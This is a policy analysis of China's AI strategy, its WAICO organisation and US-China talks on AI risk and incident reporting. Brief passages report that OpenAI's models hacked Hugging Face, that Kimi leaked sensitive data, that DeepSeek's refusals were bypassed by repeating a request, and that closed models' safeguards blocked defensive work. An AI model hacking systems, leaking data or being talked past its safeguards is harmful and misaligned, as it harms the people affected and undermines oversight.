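### The case that Beijing is not racing

The Wire China argued in 2025 that China wasn't racing to AGI. More than a year later, Gul still contrasts American "moonshot attempts" at AGI with a Chinese concern for practical applications.

 

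Chinese companies' chips are spread across dozens of competing developers. If the government made them pool those chips, the combined project would have more computing power than ByteDance has alone, and OpenAI or Anthropic would have less than five times as much as the project. That gap is still wide, but DeepSeek has done well despite a far wider one. A government determined to have the best model soon would at least be tempted to pool the chips, but Beijing has given no public sign of trying to.

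China's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips supports the same conclusion. According to TIME, American rules announced in January 2026 could have let Chinese companies buy 890,000 H200s, more than double the number of AI chips that Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year. About a third of those H200s would be enough for the four-month training run above. Beijing restricted the imports anyway, and by July it was asking for only a limited batch.

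Xi talks of superiority, and Liang and Wu talk of general AI or superintelligence, but the government could still care only about applications. The superiority Xi describes includes chips and factories, and founders don't speak for the government. State support for developers is harder to reconcile with an interest only in applications. Local governments pay part of some companies' computing costs, and officials have reportedly required senior AI staff to get approval before travelling abroad. A government that cared only about applications would have less reason to keep its best model builders at home.

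### The case that China wants the lead and lacks the means

In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues instead that Beijing treats general AI and the spread of AI through the economy as goals that reinforce each other. In this account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. If so, official enthusiasm for applications is not evidence against a race to build the most advanced AI.

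Johnson is right that the two goals are compatible, but some of the evidence is weak. Johnson cites Wu's speech as a sign that the "Party-state" considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, but Wu was speaking for a company that sells computing power.

The evidence on China's means is much stronger. Chan told a congressional committee in 2026 that Chinese developers focus their research on efficiency "largely out of necessity". Recorded Future (2025), a security company, compared China with the United States on government and venture funding, talent, regulation, diffusion, models and computing power, and found that China trailed or had no clear lead in each. It judged China unlikely to overtake the United States in a lasting way "on its desired timeline". Some Chinese companies spend their scarce computing power on models as large as K3, which suggests they would build bigger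 ones if they could.

Little direct state money seems to have gone to China's best AI developers, which counts against the view that China is trying to take the lead. DeepSeek became a leading developer with little or none, and it is unclear how much the others receive. One reply is that these companies weren't short of money. If chips are the bottleneck, a government that wants the lead should spend on chip factories and electricity, and it might even keep out foreign chips so that Chinese manufacturers have customers. This is a good reply, and it also explains the H200 limits. But a government that accepts weaker models now in return for its own chips later is delaying its attempt to take the lead by some years, so it isn't racing in the sense that OpenAI means when it warns about 2030.

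The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Several Chinese companies seem to want the most capable AI but to lack the chips for it. The leadership wants China to be first in AI broadly, but hasn't been willing to sacrifice the chip industry, or competition among its developers, to get the best model sooner. Its reluctance to make those sacrifices doesn't mean it has conceded the lead.

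### Whether the autumn of 2026 changed anything

In August, before the American models pulled ahead, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named core technology among China's main difficulties in 观察者网's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026). Cai expected further American pressure to turn the pursuit of closed American models into a competition centered on open models. Official coverage was still optimistic on October 9, when China Daily reported the smallest gap on record with the United States.

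Official policy has hardly changed since. On November 3, a week after the new Artificial Analysis index showed a much wider gap, the state planning agency said it would use practical applications to drive technological innovation, with mining, work at heights and disaster relief among its priorities. 新华社's *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026), a review of the month's AI news, reports this and describes competition as shifting from the size of models to their efficiency, cost and professional uses. Its main Chinese example is Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which cut the average cost of a task by about 60%. The review doesn't mention the wider gap, but it quotes a United Nations scientific panel's view, which suits China's trailing position, that building frontier models isn't the only way to acquire AI capabilities.

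This is weak evidence that Beijing is unconcerned. The planning agency spoke two weeks before the main American releases, and China makes its larger policy changes on a slower schedule. A change is more likely to appear at the annual economic conference in December or in the premier's work report in March.

Commentators have reacted faster. 祁 recalls that many in the industry had come to see basic models as a commodity, meaning that China and the United States would compete mainly on applications. 祁 now thinks this may have been too optimistic, and cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because Anthropic uses AI in its own research. 祁 admits there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting American advantage, and is more hopeful about Chinese video models and robots.

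虎嗅网 responds more defiantly to the same numbers, calling the December ranking a necessary coming-of-age for Chinese AI. It argues that Chinese technology companies have made real leaps only after losing outside options. It wants developers to rework their algorithms, get more out of Chinese chips and build up their own cycle of self-improving research. Neither commentator suggests that China should accept second place.

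祁's argument also weakens the case that Beijing can ignore the race. Spreading useful AI works well as a strategy as long as the second-best models are good enough and stay only months behind. But if the leaders' models speed up the leaders' own research, even a government that only wanted productive factories could come to need frontier models. The clearest signs that Beijing had changed its strategy would be an order to pool chips, a national target for model capabilities, or a decision to let developers import all the H200s they can get.

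## China's proposals for global AI governance

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they care less about who has the best model than about which models they can get and on what terms. Since 2023 China has made these countries a series of offers, which began with a statement of principles and led to an international organisation in Shanghai. If China is balancing against the United States with the help of partners, these offers should provide evidence of it.

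### From a statement of principles to an organisation

In October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip export controls, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the Initiative, China called on companies to respect the laws of every country where they offer AI, and on governments not to form exclusive groups that keep others from developing it. The Initiative set no deadlines and created no duties. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for European standards bodies, traces the later organisation, WAICO, to two of the Initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a global public good under the United Nations.

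In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution asking the international community, and rich countries in particular, to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. It passed by consensus, with US support, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*. The resolution was easy to accept because General Assembly resolutions aren't binding and this one named no sum of money. China and Zambia also lead a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on AI capacity building.

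Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Its 13 points cover safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and it treats the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). People involved told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the proposal was a response to countries in the Global South (broadly, developing countries) that wanted to narrow the gap in AI (*Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization*, 2025).

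The proposal became a treaty within a year. On July 16, 2026, foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the ceremony.

In November China hosted the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. A joint APEC text on AI reaches governments that WAICO doesn't, because APEC includes the United States and Japan, and hardly any of its rich members have joined WAICO. But APEC works by consensus, so any member can block wording it dislikes, and its statements aren't binding. Xi urged the other leaders to keep technology development open, according to the Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026). The agency reported that big-power politics overshadowed the summit, especially Xi's meeting the same day with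 Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin.

### What the founding agreement creates

WAICO is not part of the UN, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to SESEC, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. Any state may apply to join.

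The organisation's three priorities are to train people and share technology, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds that WAICO is supposed to harmonise technical standards and make different countries' systems work together.

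After the ceremony, WAICO's budget, operating mechanisms and membership structure had yet to be established, according to a Tsinghua University study cited in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order* (Vaknin, 2026). The foreign ministry discussed WAICO at a briefing in November but gave no details of its funding or governance, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026).

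These details will largely decide how much say the smaller members have. Vaknin compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China founded a decade ago. Votes at the bank depend mostly on how much capital a member holds, and China has about 26% of them, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. If WAICO's Council gave each member one vote, China would have one of 38. Its influence would then have to come from paying for most of the programmes and having most of the expertise, which might work almost as well.

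China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first founding member to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Countries usually take on a treaty's obligations only when they ratify it, so nearly four months after the signing ceremony the other members had committed to very little.

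### Who joined and who stayed away

Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. With SESEC's grouping, which puts Russia in Asia, the membership at that point looked like this:

| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30 or 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
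| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing wants to add many more members, mostly developing countries.

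In May, Basu had written that developing countries were using Chinese AI products without backing the institutions Beijing proposed. Two months later, more than two dozen of them signed. This was a diplomatic success for Beijing, though signing required almost nothing of them.

No Western country signed at the ceremony, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India also decided to stay out. The 37 countries in the table don't include the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which have money to spend on AI, or nearby Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand.

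SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their combined population is about 3.3 billion, closer to 40% of the world's, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

### What Xi offered in July

The day after the signing, Xi made four general proposals to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wanted countries to share technology openly, keep AI safe and under human control, respect different cultures, and work through the UN on common rules and standards. He also said AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, an apparent reference to the United States.

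Xi then made three specific promises. China would provide 5,000 places on AI courses for people from developing countries over five years. It would work with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, to set up centres for applying AI. And it would help 30 countries adopt "Mazu", an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

The training offer is small. China is offering 1,000 places a year to all developing countries, which is seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the G77, their main group at the UN. If only WAICO's other founding members took places, each would get about 27. The places are in seminars and short courses, not university degree programs. A small country could still benefit if it sent the right seven officials, but the training won't give any country an AI industry.

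Xi's support for open models is vaguer than many reports suggested. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian research institute ASPI, points out that he used a four-character slogan, "open source and openness", which goes back to the 2017 AI plan and covers the sharing of any useful research or technology. Xinhua used it in March for the design of AI chips. Xi therefore encouraged openness without promising that China's best models would stay open. He couldn't easily have promised that, because companies own most of the models. The state has more influence over some of these companies than it used to, and Asia Society describes DeepSeek as now partly state-owned.

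Other parts of the government followed Xi's lead. During the conference, the state planning agency published a plan for building AI capacity around the world, the industry ministry published one on AI ethics, and the internet regulator proposed international cooperation on trustworthy agents. ASPI thinks each department was asserting a role in foreign work on AI. That seems right, and it means WAICO will have to compete with Chinese ministries for projects.

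### The exchange behind the offer

WAICO makes the most sense as a bargain, though China doesn't describe it as one. Members get models, training and a part in discussions of the rules. China gets users for its technology, supporters for its standards, and more governments that object to the United States withholding technology.

Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants an AI assistant for nurses in rural clinics. It could download a small Chinese model, have engineers who trained in China adapt it to local languages, and run it on rented machines. The ministry would not have to pay an American company for each question, and neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch the model off. If WAICO later drafted a testing standard that the model already met, Zambia would have a practical reason to adopt the standard and vote for it at the UN, even if nobody pressured it to.

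In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak-based institute, Veronika Blablová suggests that norms might spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. Basu similarly predicts that China will use WAICO to agree on positions and then coordinate them at the UN.

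American policy has made China's offer more attractive. At the New Delhi AI summit in 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the United States wanted the world to use American AI "from the bottom up". A few months later, the US government briefly required a licence for foreigners to use Anthropic's strongest models. Governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's could reasonably conclude that American AI is better but that their access to it may depend on decisions in Washington.

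China can offer its partners AI models and courses, but for now it can't supply all the computing power they need. Cronin and Lai, in *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, warn that Xi wants to export a whole AI ecosystem, including chips and cloud services. But Chinese developers are short of chips. Kimi K3 is also expensive to host, so a poor country would probably have to use a much smaller model or pay someone else to run a large one.

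The support China gets in return is also limited. In Shanghai, Xi asked governments to oppose the overuse of national security arguments in AI, which Vaknin takes as an implicit criticism of American export restrictions. Even if every WAICO member agreed, the United States could keep the restrictions without their consent. Their opposition could make it harder for American officials to get other governments to help enforce the rules, which would help China, but it wouldn't bring Chinese developers many more chips.

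### How much of a public good it is

China says that it is providing international public goods. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Published model weights fit this definition unusually well, since people in Brazil can still download a model after people in Kenya have done so.

But India, which stayed out of WAICO, can download it too, so the most valuable thing China offers developing countries doesn't depend on membership. Membership adds a voice in the Council, perhaps a better chance of training and projects, and the easier export terms that China's commerce ministry has promised to members. The open models also have limits as public goods, since a large cloud company would need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3, even in a WAICO country.

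Little of what members have received so far came from WAICO. China already had AI centres with Laos, ASEAN (the Southeast Asian group) and BRICS (the group of emerging powers that includes Brazil, Russia and India). According to ASPI, the ASEAN centre, in Malaysia, promotes Chinese products and gives Chinese officials a place to lobby in private. Blablová calls WAICO mostly a "container" for existing activities between China and individual countries. Grouping these activities adds no new aid, but it can still be useful if it makes the aid more regular and lets recipients share their experiences.

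The weather system is probably the best example of a public good in Xi's speech. Storm warnings are valuable to a country whatever it thinks about technical standards, and China seems unlikely to gain much leverage from them. The models bring risks as well as benefits. Britain's AI Security Institute got round DeepSeek's refusals to help with hacking simply by repeating the request a few times. A government that builds services on such a model has to add its own safeguards, and many WAICO members have few people who could do this. Blablová hopes that the organisation will spread better safety testing, which would help these members.

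The UN is working on something very similar to WAICO. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, met in Geneva ten days before the WAICO signing. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, which Asia Society notes closely matches WAICO's programme. The overlap may mean that China wanted its own institution in place before the UN process produced anything binding. The two may also merge their work. A large Chinese contribution to the UN fund would be good evidence for the public-good reading, because China would be paying for projects it didn't control.

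The supply of free models isn't guaranteed either. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China wants open models to become the world's default but doubts that their developers can earn enough. If they run short of money, Beijing would have to subsidise them or its partners would get older models.

### Whether WAICO is a bloc

Vaknin, writing for an Israeli research institute, sees two rival blocs, an American one that depends on controlling scarce resources and a Chinese one that depends on giving away things that are cheap to copy. The American bloc includes Pax Silica, a partnership on chips, computing infrastructure and supply chains. Vaknin advises Israel to stay out of WAICO because joining could cause friction with Washington.

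The comparison with the AIIB supports this view. Israel, Britain, Germany, France, Australia and India all joined that bank in 2015 despite Washington's disapproval, but none of them is among WAICO's 37 listed members. The bank was more attractive because it had capital to lend and contracts to offer, and relations between China and the United States were better then. Still, it shows that a Chinese-led institution can attract American allies, which WAICO so far hasn't done.

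The World AI Conference has also become less Western. Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt spoke at earlier ones, but *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) found none of the prominent Western technologists or former officials there that year.

The members don't behave much like a bloc, though. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in 2024. As Basu expected, these governments seem to be taking what they can from every side. WAICO doesn't ask them to choose, and it couldn't punish them much for siding against China, because they would keep the models they had already downloaded.

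Vaknin argues that users of Chinese models will find it increasingly expensive to switch because they will have built applications and trained staff around them. This is plausible for a ministry that has bought a complete system from a Chinese supplier. It is less convincing for the models alone, because developers on marketplaces such as OpenRouter switch between them easily. If China's partners become dependent, it will more likely be on data centres, cloud contracts and maintenance than on the models.

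China's weight inside the organisation is a better reason to worry. Most other members have limited technical abilities, which ASPI argues makes it easier for China to set the agenda. Brazil, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa are large enough to object, but any member that relies on China to explain a technical standard would struggle to amend it.

WAICO is evidence of balancing, though weak. China quickly gathered a coalition in which the United States has no say. But states usually form a balancing coalition because they fear the same power, and most of WAICO's members joined because they want technology. Many would probably accept it just as happily from the United States.

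### Whether the rules would bind China

Chatham House argues that China wants to use developing countries' votes to help write the international rules for AI. The human rights campaigner Michael Caster told CEIAS that WAICO could help China do this without replacing any existing body. He said it could make Chinese ideas about state control of information seem normal to its members, who would then promote them in more influential forums. Basu adds that Chinese models may censor topics such as the right to protest wherever people use them. Users can retrain an open model to remove some of the censorship, but many won't bother, and some governments will like having it.

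So far this is a forecast. WAICO hasn't issued a standard, and Caster himself calls China's leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful". Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* reports an argument for engaging with China's proposals anyway, which is that separate safety standards would make the risks harder to manage. Asia Society suggests that outsiders could start small by becoming observers or helping with technical work on safety tests. Either would let them check whether China uses WAICO mainly for training or for politics.

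None of the proposals would limit what a Chinese developer may build. The Initiative and the Action Plan are political statements, and the UN resolution concerns aid. WAICO's announced work is training, matching suppliers with customers and harmonising standards, which restrain developers only if a government enforces them. Moonshot could train a model ten times the size of Kimi K3 without breaking any promise China made in these documents. China's own laws do restrict its companies, and China discusses AI risks directly with Washington, but neither is part of these proposals.

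Xi asked countries to build their own laws, monitoring and emergency systems, which leaves each government in charge of its own developers. Several people whom Asia Society met in Shanghai went further, saying unprompted that they would support a global standard for safety tests modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They weren't speaking for the government, and Xi proposed nothing so specific.

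China has not proposed a worldwide cap on the size of training runs, which is a little surprising because a cap could slow the United States. At present, such a cap would mostly restrict American companies, since few Chinese ones could reach it, and many developing countries might vote for it. But it would also bind Chinese developers later, once they had enough chips to compete. Beijing may simply expect Washington to refuse such a proposal. The proposals China has made would help other countries use AI and leave China free to try to reach the frontier.

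## China's talks with the United States on AI risk, and its safety rules at home

China hasn't offered to limit its own models in any of its global proposals. If it does, the offer will probably go to the United States, the only country whose models China has much reason to want limited in return. Officials from the two countries have discussed AI risk on and off since late 2023. By December 2026 they had agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, started an AI dialogue, and promised to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

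### From Bletchley to Lima

China took part in the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Along with the United States and more than 20 other countries, it signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of mostly allied governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers on testing new models before release.

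Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The governments held one round, in Geneva in May 2024. American officials objected to China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only use of AI that the two countries have ruled out together. The promise required little of either country, since neither was known to want machines to make that decision. They did not agree to any inspections, and the promise doesn't cover AI that detects missile launches or advises commanders. It binds both countries equally and doesn't affect whose models are better.

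### Three summits in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI risks jointly to this summit and the next one. The talks on AI seem to have begun only in September, apart from the private exchange about distillation in Chengdu in July.

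Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held those talks in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although the two had already discussed it in Geneva. China's state radio, in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), described them more precisely as the first under the trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, while the officials now discussing AI also negotiate tariffs and farm exports, so they can more easily trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another.

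In Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. They also approved tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They wanted their militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication soon. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

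Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xinhua mentions no new agreement on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on basic guardrails, but it is a weak source, and Xinhua would probably have mentioned an agreement that matched Xi's own request so closely. The joint text from the wider APEC meeting only encouraged a "voluntary exchange of good practices", according to *APEC live* (2026).

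### The channel for AI incidents

On September 20, after the New York talks, Bessent told reporters that Washington had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Chinese state media said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". As of the next day, Beijing hadn't said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

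By the end of the week it had. The White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. Beijing published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two lists agree on the main point but differ in several details:

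| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", a term both sides agreed to use | "AI" throughout |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The difference in names could matter. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but most researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who took the American term literally could decide that no incident had yet qualified. The Chinese wording is broader, so a chatbot that gives bad medical advice could count as an AI incident. Bessent's original condition, that an incident could affect national security, is more useful than either term, but neither government included it in its list.

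Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other. Two incidents from 2026 show why this matters. OpenAI's models hacked the American company Hugging Face that summer. If they had hacked a Chinese company instead, Washington would presumably have been expected to warn Beijing, but it might not have wanted to explain how the models did it. In the other incident, Bessent told Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Moonshot's Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The data and the model were Chinese but the recipient was American, so it is hard to say which side should have warned the other.

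In a November speech, Bessent said that either government could use the channel to report a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Open-weight models make such incidents harder to report. If someone in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack a power grid, Beijing might learn about it later than Washington did. American companies can monitor how people use their closed models, so the US government could learn of more incidents and have more to report.

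As of early December, there was no public sign that the channel was working. On October 3, a week after both governments had announced the agreement, Brown reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He may have meant only the details. On November 10, he said that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Xinhua did not mention the channel or the round of talks due that month in its account of the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, which gives officials a natural deadline.

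A communication channel between the two governments helps only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials sometimes treat contact as a favour and withhold it when relations are bad, which is when a warning about AI would matter most.

### "Always under human control" and "leave it exactly where it is"

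Hours before he met Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". He added that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice. At the White House that day, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi as showing some openness to setting boundaries and Trump as resisting them.

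*'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese readout, in which Xi suggested that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. He also said they should learn from each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about export controls. The readout also says Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. The White House hadn't published its own account by the next morning, so at that point the only official record of Trump's private remarks came from Beijing.

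Trump's claim is wrong about regulation. China regulates AI at home and wants the UN to play a larger role, whereas Trump had told the UN General Assembly two days earlier that the United States would reject any global mechanism for controlling AI. But Trump may have been right if he meant that Xi wasn't asking anyone to slow down. In his published remarks, Xi didn't call for a pause, a limit on training or a delay in releasing models. A developer could keep AI under human control, as Xi asks, while building more capable models as fast as it can.

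Some developers had asked for more the day before, at a UN Security Council session on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that all countries could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Countries would then build ways to check each other's compliance and, after that, a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, Amodei's last step, and have so far skipped the bans and checks. This was probably the easiest order, since a warning system doesn't require either government to give anything up or accept inspections.

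Others at the session worried about who would control the technology. Pakistan, a founding member of China's AI organisation WAICO, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model. His account made Chinese openness look good. It also shows how hard it is to write a rule against dangerous cyber abilities, because the defenders needed them too.

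### What China requires of its own developers

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and register it with the authorities. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Many of these tests concern politics, discrimination and privacy.

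Registration can delay a public launch, and the filtering takes work, but neither limits the size of a model. The Measures exempt research and products that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model ten times larger than any before it and use it internally without registering it under these rules.

The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the dangers that worry Amodei. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later. It covers the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. The revision gives more attention to this risk, to the use of AI to help make weapons, and to the risks of open-source models. But the framework is guidance, and it doesn't say how capable a model must be before its developer has to stop training it.

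The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a rough counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It links universities, state research bodies and other organisations that already worked on AI, and gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but it can't order a company to delay releasing a model. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 requires the state to improve its monitoring and assessment of AI risks, again without setting a threshold for frontier models.

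The October export draft does set such a threshold, but it concerns technology transfers abroad. None of these rules would do much to slow a frontier effort before launch, and a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers far more. The United States isn't stricter. Bessent told Brown that American reviews of new models are voluntary, although the government reserves the right to step in if a developer goes ahead despite safety concerns.

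The domestic rules also suggest what Chinese officials may mean by control. In September China's spy chief warned that AI could fuel "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability. An official with that worry could consider a model out of control even if it perfectly obeyed its users, if those users were dissidents. Xi's phrase can cover both this worry and the fear of machines that resist human orders, so an American and a Chinese official could agree on it while worrying about different things.

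### Who gains from a freeze

A trailing state usually gains when the leader stops and loses when it has to stop itself, but the details of a freeze make a large difference. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in the spring, and that Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from:

| Kind of limit | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
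| No model may exceed today's best | Stops at once | Catches up in about eight months, then stops |
| Everyone stops where they are | Keeps its lead | Stays behind, but falls no further |
| Only the leader slows down | Loses part of its lead | Gains ground |
| Only the follower faces limits | Extends its lead | Falls further behind |

The first kind would suit Beijing well whether or not it believed AI was dangerous, which is roughly why Washington refuses it. Sedensky notes that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. Before the summit, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this would demand a lot in return for giving up its lead.

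A freeze on AI development by everyone would hurt China if its lag would otherwise shrink, say from eight months to five, and help it if the lag would otherwise grow to 12. China therefore had more to gain from a freeze in late November 2026, when American models were pulling ahead, than in July, when Kimi K3 had nearly caught up. Yet Xi made much the same requests in Shanghai in July, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Beijing doesn't seem to adjust its safety language to the state of the race, though four months is too short a time to prove much.

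China would also have reason to worry about whether a freeze could be verified. Anyone can examine the models that Chinese developers publish, but American developers keep their best models private and sometimes use them internally for months. Beijing would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had stopped developing models or only stopped releasing them. Washington would have a similar problem with training runs that Chinese companies didn't announce. Neither side could trust a freeze until there were ways to verify commitments, which is Amodei's second step.

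Something like the third kind of limit happened in September, without any agreement. Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI also eased its pace, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned then that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Chinese developers kept going, and MiniMax and Z.ai released much better models over the following months. But the American companies also released stronger models, and their lead grew. The slowdown was probably too small or too short to test how China would respond to real restraint.

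### What China has offered to accept

China has given up little in its promises to the United States. The commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control applies to both countries. A duty to report AI incidents would too, and China might benefit more from it, because the first serious accidents with a new capability will probably happen where that capability first appears. Beijing would then learn of problems at the American frontier before its own developers reached the same point.

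The United States has asked for an end to unauthorised distillation, a limit that would mainly restrict the trailing power. Chinese officials said in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft, but they committed to nothing, and by September the commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. This is the clearest test so far of the view that China has accepted second place. A government that had done so could have agreed to protect American models in return for tariff cuts or better chips, but Beijing has declined, at least on the terms Washington has offered.

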